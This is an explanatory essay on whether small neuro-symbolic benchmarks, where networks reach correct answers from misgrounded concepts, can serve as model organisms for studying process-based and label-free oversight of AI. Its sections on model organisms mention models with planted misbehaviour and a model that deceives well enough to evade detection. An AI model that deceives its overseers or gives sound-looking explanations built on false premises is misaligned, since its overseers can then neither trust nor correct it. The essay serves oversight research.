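# Small neuro-symbolic benchmarks as testbeds for overseeing AI that reasons from wrong concepts

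## Reasoning from wrong concepts, and why one might study its oversight in small tasks

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In one common design, the neuro-symbolic predictor, a network recognises a few named properties in an input such as a photograph, and fixed logical rules derive an answer from those properties. The design appeals to engineers because the rules constrain the output and a user can look up which properties led to it. Both advantages depend on the properties meaning what their names suggest. Ordinary training does not check that they do, so a predictor can reason validly to the right answer from properties it has misidentified.

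The usual example is a car that must stop or go depending on whether a camera image shows a red light, a green light or a pedestrian, as described by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Under its rules, the car stops whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops for every pedestrian, and it makes no errors even on a training set that covers every possible case. But when it stops for a pedestrian on a road with no red light, its explanation will cite a red light, as Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem. If the same network is used in an ambulance whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at a pedestrian because the network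 classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

### From image to answer

In this literature, a concept is a discrete property with a human name, such as "a pedestrian is visible" or "this digit is 3". The predictor uses a neural network, called the concept extractor, to turn a raw input x into probabilities for the concepts. An inference layer then applies the rules, called the knowledge (K), to produce an answer y.

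In a worked example from the 2026 overview, the extractor gives a dashcam image a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The knowledge is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A probabilistic inference layer goes through every combination c of concept values and adds up the probability of those that K pairs with a given answer:

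$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_c p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

If the concepts are independent, the car may drive (no red light and no pedestrian) with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so it stops with probability 0.92.

Training adjusts the extractor to raise this probability for the correct answers in the data. The concepts enter the objective only through the sum. For a photograph of a pedestrian with no red light in view, one extractor might give 0.9 to the pedestrian and 0.2 to the red light, while another reverses the two numbers. With either extractor, the car stops with probability 0.92, so the training objective scores them equally. Under the ambulance's emergency rules, only a pedestrian is a reason to stop, so the ambulance stops with probability 0.9 using the first extractor and 0.2 using the second.

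Marconato and colleagues call the second kind of solution a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a concept extractor that reaches the highest likelihood attainable on the training set but does not match the true concepts. Many networks have bad concepts only because they were trained badly, and more examples or better optimisation should fix those. A shortcut is already optimal, which leaves no error for further training on the same kind of signal to correct. The definition also assumes that the rules, K, are correct, so the fault lies in the grounding, the link between a concept's name and the things in the world that activate it. A learned concept that does not pick out what its name says is misgrounded. The 2023 paper shows that shortcuts also affect some designs that use the rules as a training penalty or soften them with fuzzy logic.

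The standard small task in this field is MNIST-addition, in which a model receives two images of handwritten digits and must output their sum. The digits are the concepts, addition is the rule, and the training labels give the sum but not the individual digits. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues shrink the training set to two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that classifies 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. If someone reuses it for multiplication, it will compute 4 × 5 as 3 × 6 and output 18 instead of 20.

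People who write the rules can easily miss wrong concepts because they are used to ordinary logic programs, where a symbol means what the programmer decided it means. A trained network offers no such guarantee. If someone sets up ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, the network may use the first ten for the right digit. Formal verification has the same problem. A designer might prove that a vehicle's model always stops for pedestrians, but the proof is about the concept named "pedestrian". If that concept is misgrounded, the proof can be valid and the vehicle can still fail to stop for a real pedestrian.

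Task accuracy does not reveal the error either. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) calls shortcuts "invisible at the label level", and *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) says the error surfaces only later, on tasks that reuse the concepts.

### What the supervisor gets to check

Whether anyone could catch such a model before the ambulance leaves the garage depends on what they can check. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, have developed terms for this, mostly for language models.

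Outcome-based supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process-based supervision gives feedback on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic problems with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They counted wrong final answers separately from right answers reached through at least one wrong step. They did this for safety reasons, because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but not right answers reached by bad reasoning.

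One of their models learned only from whether its final answers were correct. It got 23.5% of problems wrong, and human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the correct solutions they examined. Another model, which learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step, got 22.3% of problems wrong, and raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of the correct solutions they examined. The two models therefore had similar rates of wrong answers but differed more in how often their reasoning was faulty. The gap in faulty reasoning is noisy, though. The rates were 31.7% for the first model and 18.0% for the second when one rater's objection was enough, and 7.9% and 4.8% when both raters had to object.

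Another result from the same study points the other way. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score a solution step by step, using only the correctness of final answers. The scores agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used in training. The paper acknowledges that this effect may be specific to the dataset. A plausible explanation is that wrong steps in school arithmetic rarely lead to the right number, so answers carry a lot of information about steps. How often wrong steps lead to right answers seems to vary. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found process-based supervision clearly better on competition mathematics, but warns that its dataset may overstate how often bad reasoning reaches a correct answer. Researchers can't control that rate in natural data, but in a task like MNIST-addition, the choice of rules and training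 examples determines which wrong concepts can still give correct answers. This is probably the best argument for studying such tasks.

Feedback on steps is also expensive. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a public collection of 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. Labellers must understand the steps they judge, which becomes a problem once a model works on things its supervisors cannot follow.

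Label-free supervision has therefore attracted interest. It uses no correct answers from outside and usually relies on consistency among the model's own answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a prominent method of this type, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three standard tasks, the method matched training on correct labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of label-free methods on harder data, including datasets where some other feature is more salient to the model than truth, and found none that performed reliably.

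### Task labels and concept labels

An ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor trains on a full set of task labels and lacks only concept labels, so it would be wrong to call its training "label-free". A task label is the correct final answer for a training example ("stop", or "9"), while a concept label is the correct value of a concept ("pedestrian: yes", or "the left digit is 4"). Concept labels can be expensive to collect, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview. In the alignment vocabulary, training on task labels alone is outcome-based supervision with a set of rules attached, and adding concept labels would make it close to process-based supervision. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of definitions, and it is imperfect. Feedback on a language model's steps covers both its premises and its deductions, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor's deductions are fixed and only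 its premises can be wrong.

The word "unsupervised" adds to the confusion. The 2023 paper on shortcuts calls a remedy unsupervised if it does without concept labels, such as training the network to reconstruct the input image from its concepts. These remedies still use task labels, so the paper's findings on their limits offer no direct evidence about methods that are label-free in Canavan and colleagues' sense. An experiment on those methods would have to withhold the task labels too, leaving the model with only the rules and whatever consistency they require.

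### Model organisms

Alignment researchers care about this because of scalable oversight, the search for protocols that, in the words of *Confirmation bias* (2025), "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system". The overseer is the person or AI system that does the judging, and it may know less than the model. Such protocols are hard to test because a task beyond human ability has no answer key against which to check their verdicts.

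Oversight experiments commonly simulate the overseer's ignorance on tasks where the right answers are known. In a sandwiching experiment, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) made the centre of a research agenda, a non-expert supervises a model on a task that experts can already judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) restates the measure of success as the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. Canavan and colleagues similarly train without labels, then score the result against true labels that a real superhuman task would not have. A benchmark with recorded concepts permits the same arrangement, since the experimenter can show the overseer the answers and withhold the concept labels.

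For this to be informative, the model has to fail in the right way, so it has to serve as a model organism. Biologists use fruit flies and mice to study processes they cannot easily study in people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) applied the term to alignment. It argued that a model that deceives well will evade detection, so research should start with small systems that the experimenter knows to be faulty, either because they built in the fault or because they built in a way to check for it. It proposed these systems as testbeds for scalable oversight and consistency training, among other uses. It also ranked demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, the model behaves badly because someone explicitly trained or prompted it to. Next come behaviours that appear in a training set-up chosen to favour them, then behaviours that appear under normal training,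 and finally those that appear even though the developers designed the training to prevent them.

Current usage leans towards the bottom of that scale. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define model organisms as large language models that researchers have deliberately finetuned to exhibit specific behaviours. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests label-free consistency training on four kinds of planted misbehaviour. It gives a good reason for planting the fault, which is that the ground truth is often unknown when misalignment occurs naturally.

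But planting a behaviour can also change the model in unintended ways. Wang and colleagues took 80 published organisms, each with a hidden decision rule, and retrained them on the same rules using a different finetuning method. The published versions had kept only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining recovered a significant part of both losses. In a second collection, of 19 organisms, a tool that reads words off a model's internal activations uncovered the planted behaviour better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that how well an oversight tool performs in a test may depend partly on how the organism was built.

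These works suggest three conditions for a useful model organism. The failure should arise on its own during training. The experimenter should know the truth and be able to hide it from the overseer. The mechanism behind the failure should resemble the one people fear in large models.

Small neuro-symbolic tasks meet the first condition well. Ordinary training on correct rules and correct answers can produce a reasoning shortcut without anyone planting it, and Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that shortcuts arise even with large, unbiased datasets. On the scale of Hubinger and colleagues, this is close to "normal training", though not fully equivalent, because benchmark designers often pick rules that leave room for shortcuts. These tasks are strongest on the second condition. Suites such as rsbench, a public collection of shortcut-prone tasks, supply concept labels, so an experimenter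 can withhold the labels from a method of supervision and use them to measure exactly which concepts it gets wrong.

The third is much shakier. Hubinger and colleagues listed it as a risk for their programme, because if a failure arises differently in the model organism than in practice, a fix for the organism may not work elsewhere. They proposed to test many different mechanisms and to work out why each failure occurs. The cause of reasoning shortcuts is unusually clear: the training signal fits more than one assignment of concepts. Feedback on a large model's answers could leave its intermediate reasoning undetermined in the same way. Other feared failures have no counterpart in a digit classifier, which has no intentions to conceal. A network that merges pedestrians with red lights may also contain no more accurate representation to extract, whereas in the problem of eliciting latent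 knowledge the model does represent the truth and the difficulty is getting it to report it. Wang and colleagues would also require an organism to remain a plausible instance of a capable language model, which a small image network is not. That is a strong objection to using these tasks to validate interpretability tools for language models, but a weaker one to using them to study what a given kind of feedback can and cannot determine.

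The question is whether small neuro-symbolic benchmarks make useful model organisms for research on label-free and process-based supervision, and for which parts of it. There is little direct evidence, because the two literatures have mostly developed separately. Work on reasoning shortcuts deals with trustworthiness, reuse and compliance with rules, and although the 2026 overview has a section on large language models, it focuses on small predictors. Oversight researchers run their experiments on language models. No published study appears to use shortcut benchmarks explicitly to test an oversight method, so for now any connection between the two literatures has to be inferred from results obtained for other purposes.

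## Theory: how many wrong concept mappings fit the same answers

A small task has finitely many possible concept mappings, so researchers can count those that fit the training signal before training any network. The count measures how much ambiguity a given kind of feedback leaves.

### Four digits and two sums

Take again the training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose that a single network reads each digit image separately and treats all images of the same digit alike, whether or not it reads them correctly. Its behaviour then amounts to a mapping from four kinds of image to the digits 0 to 9, and there are 10,000 such mappings. Write a(2) for the digit that the network reads off an image of a 2, and likewise for the others. A mapping fits the training data if

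$$a(4) + a(5) = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad a(3) + a(2) = 5$$

The first equation has ten solutions, because a(4) can be any digit and its value determines a(5). The second has six, because a(2) can only run from 0 to 5. The two equations share no unknowns, so any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other, and 6 × 10 = 60 mappings fit. One is the intended mapping. Another maps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 1, 3 and 6, and is the one that turned 4 × 5 into 18.

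A third training example, 2 + 4 = 6, connects the two equations. Choosing a(2) now fixes a(3) and a(4), and a(4) fixes a(5), so only six mappings remain. They all have the form

$$a(2) = 2 + t,\quad a(3) = 3 - t,\quad a(4) = 4 - t,\quad a(5) = 5 + t$$

where t is a whole number from −2 to 3. With t = 2, for example, the network reads the four digits as 4, 1, 2 and 7. In each training sum, one reading is too high by t and the other is too low by t, so the errors cancel. They would also cancel in 3 + 5 = 8, and a million pictures of that sum would not rule out any of the six mappings. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 works better. Both readings are now off in the same direction, the total comes to 4 + 2t, and only the intended mapping, with t = 0, gets it right.

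The same arithmetic works for other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback added to the two original sums | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A requirement to keep the four digits distinct | 36 |
| A concept label for the image "2" | 10 |
| A concept label for the image "4" | 6 |
| The task label 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| Task labels for the products, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| Concept labels for "2" and "4" | 1 |
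| The task labels 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues (2023) analysed each remedy for shortcuts as an extra condition on the mapping. Concept labels fix some of its values. Training on several tasks at once, such as sums and products, requires the mapping to work under every set of rules. Reconstructing the image from the concepts stops the mapping from merging different inputs. Reconstruction is the only one of these remedies that needs no further labels, but it is also the weakest here. It removes the 24 mappings that merge two digits and leaves 35 wrong ones.

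In the rows with a single extra label, a concept label for "2" leaves ten mappings, while one more answer, 2 + 4 = 6, leaves six. So feedback on an outcome can sometimes narrow the possibilities more than feedback on a step. This is an inference from a toy example, and it depends heavily on which answer the supervisor supplies. A concept label settles the concept it is about, but an extra answer rules out nothing if the errors in the remaining wrong mappings cancel out.

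### When answers determine concepts

The general version of this argument is a theorem about identifiability, which means that the available training signal, in unlimited quantity, admits only the intended solution. Write f for the concept extractor and β for the inference layer, and mark the true versions with a star. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues state that a predictor reaches the maximum likelihood if and only if

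$$(\beta \circ f)(x) = (\beta^* \circ f^*)(x)$$

for essentially every input x that occurs in the data. The circle means that one applies f first and then β. The theorem therefore constrains the composed map from image to answer and places no separate condition on f.

A concept vector is a complete list of concept values, such as (4, 5). If the rules map two concept vectors to the same answer, we can change the true extractor to output the second vector wherever it would output the first, and the resulting extractor will give exactly the same answers. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two extractors. In MNIST-addition, 100 pairs of digits share 19 possible sums, so the rules are very far from one-to-one. One-to-one rules would remove the problem, but each answer would then be little more than another name for its concept vector.

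The theorem assumes completeness, meaning that the true concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the answer. A driving dataset violates this if the human driver stopped for a fallen tree and no concept covers fallen trees. Counting the shortcuts requires two more assumptions. Extrapolability means that each image has exactly one correct concept vector, which rules out a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. Determinism means that each concept vector leads to exactly one answer, which rules out traffic rules that let a driver choose between waiting and going. Digit tasks easily meet all three assumptions, but it is less clear whether tasks with real images do. The overview treats BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam photographs, as meeting the last two, whereas rsbench, a benchmark suite by several of the same researchers, excludes BDD-OIA from the tasks its counting tool applies to.

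Under these assumptions one can forget about images and look only at mappings α from true concept vectors to learned ones. The number of deterministic shortcuts, meaning those in which the network is certain of its wrong concepts, is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

The sum runs over all mappings the network can learn and adds 1 for each one that gives the right answer on every true concept vector g in the training data. The final −1 removes the intended mapping. The formula gives 59 for the two-sum example. The 2023 version of the theorem omits the subtraction, so its totals are one higher.

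The number of possible mappings depends heavily on what the network is able to learn. If M concept vectors lead to the same answer and a network can read the whole input at once, it can map each of those vectors to any of the M, which multiplies the count by M to the power M. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of ten billion. Over all 19 sums, the complete MNIST-addition task allows about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings for a network that reads both images jointly, but only one for a network that reads each image separately, even though the rules and data are the same.

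Additional data also helps a joint reader much less. On the original two sums, it has the same 60 ways to read the training pairs. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 raises the number to 420, because the new pair has seven possible readings and the reading of the 2 in one pair doesn't constrain the reading of the 2 in another.

The choice of reasoning method does not change the number of deterministic shortcuts. The overview covers predictors that use probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic, or reasoning backwards from the answer to plausible concepts. These all behave identically once the concepts are certain, so they have the same shortcuts.

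A network can also hedge, for example by giving 70% probability to one reading and 30% to another. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that for predictors based on probabilistic logic, any blend of fitting mappings also fits. Some designs cannot represent every blend. Two fitting mappings therefore imply infinitely many optimal solutions. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that reaches maximum likelihood has the right concepts, even if it is able to hedge, provided the inference layer meets a condition called extremality. This means the layer cannot raise its confidence in an answer by splitting its probability between concept vectors that lead to different answers. Probabilistic logic meets this condition, since a network that splits its probability between (0, 1) and (0, 2) can't give any sum a probability of one. Common versions of fuzzy logic meet it too. Marconato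 and colleagues also warn in the 2023 paper that without determinism there may be hedged solutions unrelated to any deterministic one, and these may be the only optimal solutions.

### From errors in answers to errors in concepts

These results describe perfect predictors with unlimited data. A second line of work studies whether a low error rate on answers implies a low error rate on concepts for real predictors, which make some mistakes and have only finite data.

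Correct answers do not in general guarantee correct concepts. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose result Marconato and colleagues restate in the overview, measured how informative the rules are by their knowledge complexity, which is the average number of concept vectors ruled out by an answer in the data. Suppose that a car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. These three yes-or-no concepts form eight possible vectors. The answer "go" rules out seven of them, and "stop" rules out one. If half the images are labelled "go", the knowledge complexity is 4. The maximum is 7, which would require every answer to leave only one possible vector. Whenever the complexity is below its maximum, there is an extractor with zero error on answers and unlimited error on concepts.

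The unlimited error is less serious than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts. This measure goes to infinity when the network is completely sure of a wrong concept. The result also shows only that such an extractor exists, and it assumes that the network could learn any function. But it rules out any general formula that would turn a good score on answers into a guarantee about concepts.

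Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) found conditions that restore a bound, again as relayed in the overview. Their input consists of k separate items, such as k digit images, and one network reads each item on its own. The rules must also give different answers to different repeated inputs, a property called k-unambiguity. Addition of two digits has it, because 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 are different. The exclusive-or of two bits (XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1) does not, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. A network that swaps 0 and 1 then gets every answer right and every bit wrong. With k-unambiguity, as the error on answers approaches zero,

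$$\text{concept error} \le O\left(\text{answer error}^{1/k}\right)$$

To see where the root comes from, suppose the network misreads a 2 as a 3 in a fraction q of cases. When two 2s appear together, it misreads both in about q² of cases and outputs 6 instead of 4. A concept error of q therefore leads to an answer error at least on the order of q², and taking the square root gives the bound for k = 2. Ignoring constants, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% with two items and about 32% with four. The number of training examples sufficient for a concept error of ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^k.

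This reasoning only works if some training examples repeat an item, such as 2 + 2. The overview states the learnability result for any distribution of training data, but the two-sum example contradicts that. Addition is 2-unambiguous and the network reads each digit separately, but 59 wrong mappings still fit perfectly, including some that misread all four digits. The training set contains no pairs that repeat a digit. Drawing the two images of each pair independently would supply such pairs, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 removed the last wrong mappings above.

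Even where several solutions remain, they can agree on some concepts. In a related analysis that the overview summarises, He and Li (2025) showed that the concept error with unlimited data depends on how much the remaining solutions disagree. For example, after a concept label for "2", the ten remaining mappings are all correct on 2 and 3 and differ only on 4 and 5. An overseer who knew this could trust the network's concepts for 2 and 3 and use any further labels on 4 and 5.

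### Counting by machine

Counting the mappings by hand becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), which introduced rsbench, therefore supplies an algorithm called countrss that counts them without training a network. The algorithm represents each candidate mapping as a matrix A of zeros and ones that turns the true concept vector into the learned one. It then encodes the requirement that every training example must get the right answer as a formula in propositional logic, whose unknowns are the entries of A. Finally, it passes the formula to a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, either exactly or, for larger tasks, approximately.

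Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on inputs of three images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The answer was either the AND of the three bits (1 only if all are 1) or their XOR (1 if an odd number are 1). With all eight inputs in the training set, the algorithm counted 6 mappings for AND and 24 for XOR. With a single training example, it counted 192 for XOR. For AND, it counted 48 if the example's answer was 1 and 336 if it was 0.

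One can reproduce all five figures by letting the network put the three bits in any of 3! = 6 orders and read each bit correctly, flipped, always as 0 or always as 1. Four ways of reading each bit give 4³ = 64 combinations, so there are 6 × 64 = 384 candidates. On the full XOR data, a candidate gives the right answers only if it flips none or two of the bits and reads the rest correctly. There are four ways to do this, which leaves 6 × 4 = 24 candidates. On the full AND data, all three bits must be read correctly, so only the six orders remain. With a single example, exactly half of the 384 candidates give the right XOR answer. For AND, an answer of 1 requires all three readings to be 1, which is true of 8 of the 64 combinations. The other 56 give 0.

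If this reconstruction is right, the figures include the intended mapping, so the full datasets leave 5 and 23 wrong mappings, although the paper refers to 6 and 24 shortcuts. This reading fits the paper's test for shortcuts, which is a count larger than 1. The figures for a single example also count some mappings more than once, because the order makes no difference to a bit that the network always reads as 1. For example, the 48 matrices for AND encode only 34 different mappings.

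Bortolotti and colleagues take these counts as proof that XOR is more ambiguous than AND when the training set is complete. The theorem on counting shortcuts shows that this depends on the network. The next table gives the number of fitting mappings on the full data, including the intended one, for three kinds of network:

| What the network can do | AND of three bits | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|
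| Read all three images jointly, with any mapping | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| Reorder the bits and misread each in its own way (countrss) | 6 | 24 |
| Read each image separately, always in the same way | 1 | 1 |

For a network that reads all three bits jointly, AND is more ambiguous than XOR, because seven of the eight inputs have the same answer and can be mapped among themselves in 7^7 (823,543) ways. For a network that applies one reading to every image, neither rule leaves any shortcut. Flipping all three bits changes their XOR, although flipping both bits of a two-bit XOR does not. The number of shortcuts therefore depends on the type of network as well as the task, and a researcher who compares oversight methods across tasks would have to keep the network fixed.

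### The cost of checking and the number of labels

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino study how far such counting can scale. They treat the rules and training data as a list of constraints and ask which assignments of concept names to the network's outputs satisfy all of them. Most of their results consider only one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs share a name. For the two-sum example, that would mean looking at 36 mappings instead of 60.

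Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut is easy to check, but proving that none exists is as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a formula. Finding the fewest extra constraints from a given list that eliminate every shortcut is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves any of these problems quickly in all cases.

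These are worst-case results, and small benchmarks are far from the worst case. On eight tasks from rsbench, the authors' search took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, but it stopped after 10,000 solutions and, outside the digit tasks, used only two to eight synthetic examples per task. Among one-to-one assignments, two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts and two had exactly one. Two tasks about shapes and colours had 3,455 and 5,759 shortcuts, and both driving tasks reached the 10,000 limit. Adding examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero from a few examples also holds for the full training set, while a large count may shrink.

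Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping any two concepts must break a constraint. Checking for such swaps is quicker than a full search, but a task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. They give an example with three outputs and the names 0, 1 and 2, where each output must be one more than the last, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two names breaks a constraint, but rotating all three does not, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. One concept label is enough to rule out the shortcuts in this example, because it fixes the rotation.

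This raises the question of how many concept labels a supervisor needs when the answers leave several mappings open. Suppose there are r concept names and k wrong mappings. Each label has one of r possible values, so q labels can distinguish at most r to the power q mappings, and identifying the right one takes at least

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

labels. In the other direction, it is always enough to label every output on which the fitting mappings disagree. Takemura and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with four outputs and four digits, where the first and last must add up to 3 and so must the middle two. Eight one-to-one mappings fit. Learning that the first output is 0 forces the last to be 3 and leaves two mappings, and a label for either middle output decides between them. Two labels suffice, which is the theoretical minimum. The two-sum example behaves the same way: sixty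 mappings over ten digits require at least two labels, and labels for "2" and "4" are enough.

Logarithmic growth would greatly help process-based supervision, because a few well-chosen labels could rule out an enormous number of wrong mappings. But the theory assumes that the network treats all images of a 2 alike, so one label is enough to settle a concept. A real network can learn the label for one image and still misread others. Choosing the best label also requires the supervisor to know which mappings are still possible, which brings back the hard search problem.

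The repair experiments suggest that favourable cases are mostly simple ones. The greedy algorithm finds a shortcut, fixes one concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. Without the one-to-one restriction, the digit tasks needed one or two fixed concepts. The driving task BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its concepts fixed, which amounts to labelling every concept. A reduced version of one of the shape-and-colour tasks also needed all eight. On two other tasks the algorithm did not finish within 100 rounds. The paper attributes one of these failures, on a synthetic driving task, to the task's weak constraints. This seems inconsistent with the algorithm, because each round fixes a concept that was still open, so a task with 21 concepts should take at most 21 rounds. The failures probably come from some detail of the experiment that the formal description leaves out.

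### What the data permit and what training selects

All of these results concern which solutions a training signal permits. If only the intended mapping fits, any network that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts, provided the assumptions hold. A supervisor could use such a result as a certificate. Finding that other mappings also fit is much less informative because, as Marconato and colleagues note, loose rules allow shortcuts but do not guarantee them.

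The proportion of fitting mappings that are wrong is not the probability of learning a wrong one. In the two-sum example, 59 of the 60 fitting mappings are wrong, but this does not make a wrong outcome 98% likely, because training does not draw a mapping at random. The theory mostly assumes that the network can express every function and is equally likely to learn any of those that fit equally well, but real networks learn some functions much more easily than others. The 24 mappings that merge two digits will turn up more often than in a random draw if training tends to merge concepts, and less often if it tends to keep visibly different images apart.

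Training may also stop before it reaches any of the solutions in the count. The overview reports that predictors based on fuzzy logic, and those that work backwards from the answers, are more prone to getting stuck in poor solutions, even though they have the same deterministic shortcuts. A certificate covers only what the training data contain. The four sums that leave a single mapping for 2, 3, 4 and 5 do not determine how the network reads a 7. To find out which mapping a network has learned, a researcher has to train it and compare its concepts with the recorded ones.

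## Experiments that supervise the intermediate concepts

An overseer can check a neuro-symbolic predictor's derivation by reading it, but has to look at the image to check the concepts.

### One explanation, with and without the photograph

Suppose that the car which classifies pedestrians as red lights stops for a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights. Written out, its reasoning has three lines:

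1. There is a red light.
2. If there is a red light or a pedestrian, the car must stop.
3. The car must stop.

An overseer who has only this text will find nothing wrong with it, because line 2 is a correct traffic rule, line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and stopping was the right action. If the overseer also has the photograph, they will immediately reject line 1.

The overseer without the photograph would approve every explanation this predictor could produce. The predictor's rules are fixed and its inference layer applies them correctly, so the reasoning is valid whether the concept extractor is accurate, misgrounded or untrained. The overseer's approval therefore provides no information about the extractor. Checking the answer doesn't help either, because a reasoning shortcut gets the training answers right. This argument follows from how these predictors work, and no experiment seems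 to have tested it with actual overseers.

Even an overseer who has the photograph will find nothing wrong in many checks, because line 1 is true whenever there really is a red light. If 5% of the photographs in which the car stops showed a pedestrian and no red light, the overseer would need to check 59 randomly chosen explanations for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. The overseer may also not notice that the car has missed a pedestrian when the photograph shows a red light too, since the explanation above is then true and enough to justify stopping. Labels for every concept in the photograph would record the pedestrian and so expose the omission.

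Some designs do not guarantee valid inference. The semantic loss, for example, uses the rules only as a penalty during training. A second neural network can produce the answer, which need not follow from the concepts. Checking the inference would be useful there, but the overseer would still have to check the concepts separately.

### Remedies on arithmetic tasks

The most systematic comparison of remedies is by Marconato and colleagues (2023). They tested three designs: DeepProbLog, which uses probabilistic logic; Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which use fuzzy logic; and the semantic loss with a neural answer layer.

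Their first experiment changed only the architecture. They trained models on MNIST-addition, with all 100 digit pairs, until 30 of each design fitted the answers almost perfectly. When the network read both images jointly, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic-loss models and all of the LTN models learned a shortcut. When one network read each digit separately, none did. For the XOR of three bits, the rates were 100% and 0% for all three designs. These results agree with the theoretical counts for the two architectures. The improvement required no concept labels, but developers must know that the input consists of separate items that a network can read in the same way. This is true of digits in separate images but not of a street scene, where the contents overlap.

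Separate reading stops being sufficient when the training data leave out some combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of the addition task with only 16 of the 100 pairs, of which eight combine even digits and eight combine odd digits. The even pairs give four equations:

$$a(0)+a(6)=6,\quad a(2)+a(8)=10,\quad a(4)+a(6)=10,\quad a(4)+a(8)=12$$

As before, a(4) is the digit that the network reads off an image of a 4. It can be any digit from 4 to 9, and once it is known, the equations determine the readings of the other four even digits. The odd digits work the same way, with a(9) in place of a(4). That makes 6 × 6 = 36 mappings that fit the equations, although the paper gives the number as 49. Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should therefore be enough to determine all ten digits, and these are the concept labels the researchers supplied.

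They also tried two remedies that need no labels, image reconstruction and an entropy term. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often. The next table gives F1 scores for answers, then for concepts. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a class and what share of that class's members it finds. Here it runs from 0 to 100.

| Added to training on the sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
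|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

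The concept scores are near zero because a model can satisfy the training equations while misreading the digits. Marconato and colleagues report that DeepProbLog and LTN, without any remedy, used only three of the ten digits. One mapping of this kind reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7. It gets every training sum right even though it misreads every digit.

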